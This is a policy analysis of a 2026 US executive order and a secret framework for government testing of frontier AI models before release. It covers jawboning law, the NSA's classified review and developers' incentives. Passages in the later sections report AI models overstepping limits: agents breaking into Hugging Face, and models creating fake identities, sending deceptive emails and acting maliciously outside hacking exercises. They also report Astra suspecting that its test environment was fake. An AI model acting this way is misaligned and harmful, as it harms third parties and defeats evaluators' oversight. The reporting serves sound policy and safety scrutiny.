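### Whether this amounted to licensing

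The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published after agencies had finished the framework in August, makes the fullest case for the claim in its title. The centre, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together gave the president control over the standards a model must meet, who receives it early and when the public can use it. It calls the export controls on Anthropic an "implicit threat" to every later developer. It also worries about favouritism, and gives the hypothetical example of an administration that lets the Republican National Committee use a model early before an election but refuses the Democrats. With a secret list of customers, the public would have no way of noticing.

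The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, though he wants government oversight of frontier models and had cautiously preferred Order 14409 to no order at all. He called the new practice "maximally terrible" because officials were deciding case by case, in private, and wrote that Altman had "no choice but to play ball". He did not blame the order, since he thought the White House would have made the same demand without it. He was encouraged that officials had treated OpenAI in a similar way, because he thought this weakened the suspicion that they were simply out to hurt Anthropic.

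Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who co-wrote *Kicking the Tires*, used the phrase "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" when the White House opposed wider access to Mythos, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. By the time of the GPT-5.6 launch, he had a stake in the matter because he had just announced that he would join OpenAI to work on policy (a news report quoted by the link blog skybrian).

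The White House replied that the June order rules out mandatory licensing and that all the tests and meetings were voluntary. Lawyers had read the order in much the same way. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues concluded that the order lets a developer decline without punishment and gives officials no way to hold up a launch. They wrote that a company that declined would face "commercial and reputational consequences, not legal ones". They added that a voluntary request might still put considerable pressure on companies, because the federal government is a major customer.

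This reading of the order is sound, but the critics are mostly worried about powers outside it. Lutnick had shown on 12 June that he could take a model off the market under export law, and nothing in Order 14409 prevented him from doing so again.

"Licensing" does not quite describe this arrangement. Under a licensing law, releasing a model without approval would be illegal, but OpenAI would not have broken any known rule by launching to the American public on 26 June. A licence applicant can also usually expect published criteria and some way to appeal, and OpenAI had neither.

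The delay probably did OpenAI little direct harm. Mowshowitz pointed out that such delays slow the release of models but not their development, and that the first few weeks matter little because companies need the time for other work anyway. Investors worried more about not knowing what would happen next. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

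### What separates persuasion from coercion

American lawyers call this kind of informal pressure jawboning. The word became common in politics after 1962, when John F. Kennedy threatened steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to get them to hold down prices. Lakier (2026) tells that story in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* before turning to pressure on speech, where the Supreme Court has set limits. Those limits come from the First Amendment, so they would not obviously have helped the steel companies, whose complaint was about prices.

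The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications that it considered harmful to young people. The commission had no power to punish him, but in its notices it mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions and told him that the police had the lists too. An officer later visited to see what he had done. He stopped selling the books. The state argued that he had been free to ignore the notices, and refusing would have broken no law. The Court held that his compliance was still not voluntary, because "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution (reprinted in *American Constitutionalism*).

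All nine Supreme Court justices applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurance companies in New York. According to the NRA, a gun-rights group, she told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. At that stage of the case, the Court had to assume this account was true. It held that an official may criticise a group forcefully and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use the power of her office to suppress its speech.

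To bring such a claim, a plaintiff must describe conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action intended to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts had looked at the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. The justices called these factors helpful guideposts, and none is decisive alone. A threat does not have to be explicit. An offer of leniency can be just as coercive, since "comply or I'll prosecute" and "comply and I'll look the other way" have the same effect.

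Four weeks later the Court made some of these claims much harder to bring. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), state governments and social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts, including posts about COVID-19. The justices ruled against them six to three because they had not shown standing, meaning a personal injury that the court could trace to the officials and remedy. Each user had to show that a particular official pressured a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed the user's posts (Supreme Court, 2024). According to the official summary on FindLaw, the platforms had their own reasons to remove such material and had often used their own judgment. Because the plaintiffs wanted a court order covering the future, they also needed evidence that the pressure was continuing.

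Lakier argues that outsiders must prove that a company acted only because of an official request, but that a company officials pressure directly does not have to. The company's injury is the threat to its own freedom to decide what to publish, and under *Vullo* a threat can be unlawful even if it fails. OpenAI would therefore not have to prove that the request was the only reason it limited GPT-5.6. It would have to show that officials conveyed a threat in order to suppress speech protected by the First Amendment.

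### The request to OpenAI under that test

OpenAI's best evidence of a threat would be the events of the previous two weeks. Cairncross and Kratsios advise the president and could not easily have punished the company themselves, but Lutnick could. Twelve days before he spoke to Altman, he had sent Anthropic its letter, which followed an informal request to withdraw Fable. Anthropic's two models were still offline when he and Altman spoke. An executive who knew this could reasonably have expected a refusal to bring a similar letter, even if Lutnick never mentioned one.

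Some of the reported wording would also help OpenAI. An official who wants the government to have "approved" a model sounds more like a regulator than an adviser, although this wording is from a source's summary, not a quotation from the call. Altman also wrote that the limited preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", which is good evidence that the request changed the company's plans.

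The government could answer much of this. Nobody has reported that an official threatened OpenAI, and the company had been cooperating since before the letter to Anthropic. OpenAI publicly presented its decision as voluntary. It also gave its own reason for releasing the models in phases, saying that Sol was a large step up in capability and that tests could not capture every way people might use it. A judge might conclude that OpenAI found the request annoying but sensible. Still, the distributor in *Bantam Books* was also legally free to refuse, so calling the decision voluntary would not settle the case. OpenAI would have a respectable argument on the question of a threat alone.

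OpenAI would have more trouble showing that officials wanted to suppress speech. Vullo allegedly targeted the NRA because of its views on guns. The officials who approached OpenAI were reportedly worried about what hackers could do with Sol, and none of the reports suggests that they objected to an opinion it might express. Whether releasing a model counts as speech is also unsettled. An argument based on the user's speech instead of the developer's might avoid that question. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, discussed a request for a court order that would make OpenAI cut off a man accused of stalking, and suggested that such an order would raise First Amendment questions because he used ChatGPT to create speech. The argument is stronger for a person who loses all access to ChatGPT than for one who has to use GPT-5.5 for another two weeks.

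Lakier's reading of *Vullo* would give OpenAI a somewhat better chance. She reads the decision as barring officials from using informal pressure to evade the First Amendment's limits on their formal powers. If releasing a model were speech, a compulsory delay might be an unlawful prior restraint, and OpenAI could argue that officials had used a phone call to obtain what they could not have ordered. But Lakier warns that lower courts may not read the decision so broadly, and the argument still depends on treating the release as speech. OpenAI would probably lose on the public evidence.

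The result could be different if officials had asked for changes to what Sol says about politics. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly demand such changes as a condition of release, which would be much closer to the facts of *Vullo*. Nothing suggests that Altman's "many changes" were political, but he has not disclosed what they were.

### Why a court may never hear such a case

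The company that officials pressure is rarely the one that sues. Publishers brought the *Bantam Books* case, not the distributor who had received the notices. The NRA sued Vullo, while Lloyd's paid a $5 million fine and cut its ties with the group. When an Illinois sheriff pressed credit card companies to stop serving the website Backpage, they complied, and it was Backpage that sued. Lakier argues that because regulators can investigate a business, audit its taxes or block its mergers, suing them is often not worth the trouble, even when the law favours the business.

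OpenAI had several reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. It had confidentially filed to go public, it had a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, and it was helping the same officials design the process that would apply to its next model. Winning a lawsuit would also have gained it little. Congress lets people claim damages from state officials who violate their free speech rights, but it has never passed an equivalent law for federal officials. OpenAI could have asked a court to order an end to the pressure, but the pressure had ended by 9 July.

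Some targets do sue. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, sued the Federal Trade Commission in February 2026, according to Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026). The company accused the commission of making burdensome demands for information and discouraging advertisers from using its ratings. Anthropic sued the Pentagon over its exclusion from military work. Both companies faced lasting damage to their business, so they had less to gain from waiting than OpenAI did.

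Customers who had to wait for Sol would have struggled to challenge the government in court. Suppose a small security company asked for early access and did not get it. OpenAI might never have put the company on its list, in which case the government did nothing to it. If officials removed it from the list, the company would need to prove this to satisfy *Murthy*, but neither OpenAI nor the White House has published the list or the feedback. The company would also have had only 13 days to find a lawyer, file a claim and persuade a judge before the launch made an order pointless.

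Lakier therefore considers remedies outside the courts. Civil liberties groups have drafted model laws that would make federal officials disclose when they contact social media companies about content, what they asked for and why. She sees no reason to confine such rules to social media. A similar rule covering contact with AI developers could have required Lutnick to record what he told Altman on 24 June. She also suggests that lawmakers could require disclosure from the companies under pressure. In OpenAI's case, that might have revealed which customers the government turned down and what the company changed before the launch.

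## The unpublished framework of August 2026

While Sam Altman was negotiating the launch of GPT-5.6 with Lutnick and Bessent, federal agencies were writing the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered on 2 June. A White House official said they finished it by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August officials described it to a group of AI companies and told them the White House would not publish it. Almost everything the public knows about its contents therefore comes from unnamed people who attended the briefing or heard about it afterwards.

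### Drafts and lobbying

In the order's Federal Register text, Trump told the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", so some companies were bound to see it early. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft before the deadline. But on the morning of the briefing, Semafor reported that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen details. Both reports could be right if the companies had commented on an early outline but not seen the final text. Nobody has reported which of the companies' suggestions the agencies accepted.

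The best-documented dispute concerned open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for compulsory government reviews of both open and closed models, according to Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of American reporting. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to tighten restrictions and so secure their own lead. These executives used private texts and calls to build a case that open models were good for American innovation, according to a press account quoted in Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026). Several of their companies make open models or sell hardware to businesses that use them.

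By early August, 25 companies and organisations had signed a letter against early limits on open-weight models. The signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and IBM, but not Anthropic, Google or xAI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Lutnick in Washington the week before the briefing. The framework then left open models out. The timing suggests that the lobbying worked, but the administration already favoured open models and might have left them out anyway.

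Meanwhile, in mid-July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations got early access to the latest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the White House does not give approvals for AI releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC story. The reply concerned releases, not the early access that CNBC's sources had described.

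### The briefing of 4 August

The Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, hosted the briefing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia sent representatives. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a variety of smaller companies also attended, while *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cited a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room. Officials held more than one meeting that day, which may explain the difference.

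The order classifies the process for measuring a model's hacking ability but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. The White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". The White House gave no fuller explanation. Yet officials told the companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework later in August, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

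### Which models are covered

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that the framework limits the term "covered frontier model" to closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security. People briefed on the framework said that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) gave a slightly narrower definition, based on cybersecurity and hacking capabilities as measured by benchmarks.

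Either version is narrower than the order, which did not exclude open models. "State-of-the-art" is also a relative term, while a threshold of hacking ability can be absolute. If the NSA decided that a model is dangerous when it can take over a certain simulated network in half its attempts, the first model to do so would clearly be covered. A rival's model that did so eight months later would be just as useful to a criminal, but its developer could argue that it was no longer state of the art. The 2023 pledges had the same loophole, because their first version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best.

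Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but thought Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might fall outside it. They also expected developers and officials to disagree about what counts as state of the art. Under the usual reading of the order, the NSA director has the final say, but no public account explains how the NSA's secret threshold fits with the framework's wording.

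### From first contact to the end of the window

IAPS, an AI policy think tank, divides the order's process into three steps. The table breaks these steps down further and adds what people at the briefing told reporters.

| Stage | What the order provides | What the press reported in August | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | A developer may ask whether a model it is building is covered | Officials want versions as close to release as possible | How soon officials must reply |
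| Benchmark | Agencies measure hacking ability in a classified process | Only closed, state-of-the-art models count | The tests, the threshold and any way to contest the decision |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Secure storage, detailed access logs and reviewers from several offices | Any minimum period, and whether developers must remove safeguards |
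| Trusted partners | Developer and government may choose them together | No criteria | Who qualifies, and whether allied governments can |
| End of the window | No approval requirement | Nothing | Whether the developer gets a written result, and what officials do if they are alarmed |

The preference for nearly finished models avoids a problem government testers had with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, when they received an early version that struggled to use tools. But it leaves a company little time to fix a serious flaw before its planned launch, and officials may not see a model until the company's staff have used it for months. Nolan points to this gap because OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during the evaluation of an unreleased model. A test in the last month before launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

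Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but it is unclear whose employees this means. Nolan took it to mean the developer's, which would be a remarkable concession, since the company would have to stop using its best model while officials examined it. However, the order calls for protection against insiders in connection with the government's access, so the phrase may refer to federal staff. The secure storage and access logs would fit with the same precautions. A developer would need to know which reading is right before agreeing to a full month.

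### Open models and Chinese models

The framework reportedly also contains a clause that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. This clause alone would still allow the government to test an open model before release, but the definition of a covered model excludes open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, adds that exempt models could face review later if their capabilities jump.

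The exclusion is hard to defend on technical grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its filters after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable, but nobody can take back published weights. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for open models with strong hacking skills. The administration's reasons are mostly economic. Cairncross said that open models have a "tremendous role", according to The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, and the exclusion spares companies trying to catch up with the three leaders. The exclusion does less harm while American open models trail the best closed ones.

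A voluntary scheme based on access before release was unlikely to reach Chinese models, which several headlines said would escape US testing. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese families of open models. Companies cooperate partly to stay on good terms with the US government, which matters much less to a developer in Beijing. CAISI can still test Chinese models after release, as it did before the order.

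The government has other ways to limit the use of Chinese models in the United States. Officials had considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which would cut them off from American trade unless they had a licence. They had also considered a public warning from the NSA and Cairncross's office, and an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials could not use any of these measures to find out how dangerous a model was before its release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to Biden's White House, thought the exemption might give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". This is plausible if the review delays American closed models, although a delay of up to 30 days is short compared with DeepSeek's lag behind the American frontier, which CAISI estimated in April at eight months.

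### The NSA and CAISI

CAISI had been the government's main tester of unreleased models until June, when Trump signed an order giving the NSA the decisive role. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's story. Some people in the administration complained that the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

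Despite the pause, CAISI published reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, later that summer. The instruction may have covered only American models, or officials may have made exceptions. CAISI also kept testing in private, including during the limited preview of GPT-5.6. The framework reportedly assigns the review to officials from several offices, so CAISI may well take part, though no published document gives it a role. CAISI's agreements with developers also cover biological and other dangers that the order leaves out.

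The NSA wants to do more than test models. "We want access to all the models", its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference later in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not name any company that had agreed, and his remarks did not show that the voluntary programme was running. "Access" could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy on government computers, or testing an unreleased model. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president had separately told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

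CAISI has relied heavily on hacking competitions and simulated networks, some of them public. The NSA does classified testing, so it can try a model against the defences of real military systems, which a civilian office cannot do. The New York Times reported that the agency was already doing this with a version of Mythos, and was also checking whether the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA also knows foreign hackers' methods, so it could judge whether a model offers them anything new. That would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a bypass of Fable's safeguards added much to what attackers could already do.

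Secure facilities also protect outsiders from the models being tested. In July Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol against real people and organisations during hacking tests in which it had deliberately given them internet access. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. A laboratory cut off from the internet would prevent such incidents, although its staff might never learn that a model behaves this way online.

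The NSA is also an eager buyer of hacking tools, so a developer that lends it a model for a safety test might reasonably want a guarantee that nobody will use the model to break into foreign networks. The order calls for rules on how the government may use a submitted model, but these are presumably in the unpublished text. Storing models from several companies would also create an attractive target for spies. The Congressional Research Service warned in July about concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems.

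Nobody outside the process can catch the NSA's mistakes. Liu (2026), in *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*, objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and take no money from the developers they would assess. These assessors would be independent of the companies but less independent of the NSA, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to. They could still find technical errors, though their work would add some time to a window that is already short.

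Published results let outsiders spot discrepancies, such as the conflicting scores for o1, and let Epoch AI estimate how far Mythos was ahead of the trend. If the most informative tests of 2026 are secret, researchers cannot make such checks, and a hospital choosing a model for its security team cannot use the results.

### How much needs to be secret

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. The most realistic test of a model's hacking ability uses software flaws that nobody has repaired, and publishing a list of those would help criminals. Developers could also train on published tasks, which would raise their models' scores without making the models better at hacking. A company that wanted to avoid the review could train its model to fail the tasks. Even publishing only the threshold might tempt a developer to keep its model just below it.

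These arguments apply much less to the rest of the framework. A criminal gains nothing from knowing how many days the NSA has to answer a developer, or whether a company can appeal. Britain's institute has published how often models took over its simulated networks, and those figures gave attackers no guide to any real network. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites export controls as a precedent. For decades officials published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that brought a product under the controls, while keeping their assessment methods classified.

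The precedent is imperfect, since an engineer can read off a key's length but has to test a model to learn how well it hacks. De Mooy suggests several measures that would not reveal any test questions. Developers could use a public screen, based on computing power or broad capabilities, to know when to expect a review, and the classified tests would then decide the matter. Release would be the default when the window closes, unless officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why. She also wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the outcomes were.

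Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, makes a libertarian case against the framework's secrecy. He accepts that some details should stay classified, but argues that the purpose of an evaluation is to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. If outsiders cannot see the criteria or the results, they have to trust both the company and the White House, and may suspect that a favoured company got an easy pass. He concludes that a framework raising more questions than it answers is "worse than no framework at all". This goes too far, because a secret test can still lead a company to fix a dangerous flaw. But it can do little to reassure anyone, and a company that advertised having passed would be asking customers to rely on a standard they could not read.

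Smaller developers complain that their largest competitors learned the rules first. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that were not briefed may decline to volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining. Nolan reports that some makers of open models fear customers will prefer closed products that seem to have government approval, and do not know whether they could submit their own models. The secrecy barely affects a start-up whose model is far from the frontier for now, since the framework would not cover it. It probably does more harm to a security company that hopes to become a trusted partner. The company has no published criteria to meet, and its rivals may get a powerful new model weeks earlier.

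In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies (Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had earlier compared AI companies to banks, whose outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation (Rocco, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). The comparison supports a middle course, since American regulators publish the rules for banks but keep their ratings of individual banks confidential.

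The letter did not bring a quick change. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. When Liu wrote on 9 October, there was still no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for trusted partners. As of early December 2026, no official text, full leak or announced revision appeared to be public. The agencies could have changed the framework since August without anyone outside the process knowing.

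## Who submits models, who does not, and why

On 7 August 2026, three days after officials briefed AI companies on the unpublished framework, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a model called Astra. The company could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety policy. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing the model. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The launch is the best documented since officials finished the framework, but the public record does not establish that the model went through the government's review.

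### What is known about the Astra review

The delay seems to have been OpenAI's own decision. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In June, by contrast, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). By the company's definition, this rating means the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

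The best evidence that American officials had Astra before launch comes from *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). A company spokesperson told reporters that a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government, would have access to the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI did not say who the other testers were, which agency was involved, or when officials got access.

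The spokesperson described the alpha testers as people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. That description fits an agency using Astra to repair its own systems at least as well as one measuring how dangerous the model is. The group also included companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, whereas Order 14409 offers the government access to a model before other partners receive it. If officials got Astra on the day of the first announcement, they had it for 27 days before launch, close to the order's maximum of 30. But they had no head start over the companies if both got it at the same time.

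OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, names several outside testers in its accounts of external evaluations. They include Britain's AI Security Institute but no American agency. OpenAI may have worked with CAISI or the NSA and left them out because their results were classified. It may also have relied mainly on the British institute to keep its August promise, in which it did not specify which country's government agencies it meant.

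### What the named testers found

The British institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. The connection and everything behind it were simulated. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise. In some of these, it invented an identity to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in two of 500 runs. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be fake, so the institute could not tell whether it would behave this way on a real network.

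Irregular, a security company, set Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did see one when they told Astra to break into a widely used browser, with up to 64 helper agents and no advice. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release.

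These results do not contradict each other, because the targets and setups differed. But a government that had only Irregular's findings could reasonably have rated Astra below Critical. Most of the evidence for the higher rating came from tests that OpenAI ran itself and chose to publish.

OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, a version of its model without the usual refusals, and SecureBio tested the model's capabilities with OpenAI's filters off. It is not publicly known whether the US government received the same version.

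Before the launch, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, isolated its test environments more strictly and began monitoring all internal use of the model with tools. It also trained Astra to better resist hostile requests, and added a monitor that can pause a customer's session if the model seems to exceed its instructions. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, Fried (2026) reported that only a small group would get the strongest hacking features, and that this restriction would hinder some legitimate security work.

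OpenAI attributed these measures to its own safety policy and to the July break-in at Hugging Face, after which it paused new training for two weeks. It did not credit a government tester with any of them. After the GPT-5.6 talks, Sam Altman had at least mentioned "many changes", but did not list them.

OpenAI released Astra first to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The defenders therefore had a short lead over the public, whereas Anthropic had limited the first Mythos model to selected partners for months.

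### The record by company

The White House has not published a list of participants. It announced no agreements after the August briefing, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names six companies as taking part in the process, but a company can attend a briefing without submitting a model. OpenAI went further in June by saying it would comply with the order, according to Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026).

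The table lists signed agreements separately from models that US officials are known to have examined or used before public release. Most of the known cases predate the framework.

| Developer | Testing agreement with CAISI | Named in the framework process | Models known to have reached US officials before public release | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes | o1 (2024), GPT-5.6 (2026), GPT-6 Astra (2026, purpose of access unclear) | NIST, OpenAI, Forlini, AI Now Institute |
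| Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), Claude Fable 5 (2026) | NIST, Anthropic, AI Now Institute |
| Google | May 2026 | Yes | None named by NIST | NIST, AI Now Institute |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Yes | None named by NIST | NIST, AI Now Institute |
| xAI | May 2026 | Not named | None named by NIST | NIST |
| Meta | None announced | Yes | None named by NIST | NIST, AI Now Institute |
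| Nvidia | None announced | Yes | None named by NIST | NIST, AI Now Institute |

"None named" does not mean that a company refused to submit models. NIST did not name the models in its May count of evaluations, and officials later told CAISI to pause its public reports. Google could have submitted every model it has built since May without NIST announcing it, and a company may disclose a test in its own documents that the government never mentions. The table stops at GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show whether companies submitted Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or other later releases.

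The clearest reported refusals concern Britain. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the AI Security Institute would not be able to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Both companies had worked with the institute since 2024, and OpenAI had given it Astra only weeks earlier. American testers may still have had access to the new models. But the reports show that an established arrangement can lapse quickly when nothing obliges a developer to continue it.

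### Reasons to take part

The government is a large potential customer. In June a presidential directive told defence and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with the industry and to give their staff the most advanced models without delay, according to Defense One. In August OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 to federal customers through a service that had the government's security approval for cloud products. *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand*, a Particle.news summary, mentions Pentagon agreements for classified networks with eight suppliers, not including Anthropic.

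No published rule makes such contracts depend on submitting models for testing. But the NSA decides which models the framework covers and also wants to use the models in its own work, so a developer that hopes to sell to the agency has a reason to cooperate when it asks for early access. The June directive weakens this pressure a little by telling agencies to buy from several suppliers rather than depend on one. A company that annoys one office may still be able to sell to another.

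Taking part also gives a company some influence over the rules. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies in the process would receive the framework's details, which would make it hard for other companies to lobby against specific clauses. OpenAI gave a similar reason for limiting GPT-5.6 in June, saying in a statement quoted in teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6* that it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". A company that expects to launch several large models a year may accept one delay in exchange for a more predictable process later.

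Companies also submit models because they fear a sudden ban. For Anthropic the threat is explicit, because Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the June export controls. Submission is voluntary, but Anthropic could provoke him to use that right if it went back on its promise of wider access before release. Other developers have made no such public promises, but they saw the government impose the June controls.

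A company might also hope for protection from blame. If criminals used its model to shut down a hospital, it could point out that federal experts had examined the model first. This protection seems weak, since Anthropic was accused of "recklessness" in the Fable episode despite government testing before launch. A company may also be unable to publish the result of a classified review in its own defence.

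### Reasons to stay out

The most obvious drawback of submitting a model is delay. A developer that has finished its own tests may have nothing to do but wait during the government's review. How much this matters depends on the competition. OpenAI said at launch that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and a claim like that can go out of date in weeks.

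Under a voluntary scheme, companies also have no guarantee that their rivals will wait. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accept a month's review, each loses about the same amount of time and their relative positions barely change. If one of them stops submitting models, the other two lose up to a month against it with each release. Developers of open models don't face this choice because the framework doesn't cover them.

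Trade secrets are a more serious worry for a model than for most products, because a stolen copy works as well as the original. OpenAI had just encrypted its saved copies of Astra and restricted who inside the company could reach them. If it sent a copy to a government laboratory, that copy's safety would depend on the laboratory's security. Testing through the company's own servers avoids handing over a copy, but it lets the company see the testers' questions. The NSA may not accept that when the questions are based on classified knowledge.

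A company that submits a model may be unable to dispute the judgment it receives. The Next Web pointed out that developers cannot publicly evaluate or challenge classified benchmarks and undisclosed thresholds. This objection is stronger for a newcomer than for OpenAI, whose executives can call the officials involved. It also applies partly to companies that do not submit models, because Lutnick gave Anthropic no standard to meet when he restricted Fable.

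### An illustration of the choice

The following example is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that a government review would delay a launch by 10 days. Suppose also that a company which refuses the review might later face a ban costing it 18 days of sales, the length of Anthropic's suspension in June. If joining removed the risk of a ban completely and had no other benefit, the company should join only if

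probability of a ban × 18 > 10

which means a probability above 10 ÷ 18, or about 56 per cent. Few executives would think a ban that likely, so on these figures fear alone would not persuade many companies.

The assumptions can be relaxed. Let *d* be the days of delay, *b* the value of other benefits measured in days of sales, and *r* the share of the ban risk that joining removes. The company should join if the probability of a ban exceeds

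(*d* − *b*) ÷ (18 × *r*)

| Assumptions | *d* | *b* | *r* | Ban probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0 | 1 | 56% |
| Federal contracts and influence are worth four days of sales | 10 | 4 | 1 | 33% |
| Eight days of the review overlap with normal launch preparation | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |
| Joining removes only half the risk of a ban | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | More than 100% |
| Eight days overlap, and joining removes half the risk | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 22% |

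Overlapping the government's tests with the company's own makes the largest difference. A company that already spends weeks on safety tests can let officials test at the same time, and then even a modest fear of a ban is enough reason to join. If it also gets the other benefits, it should join even without that fear.

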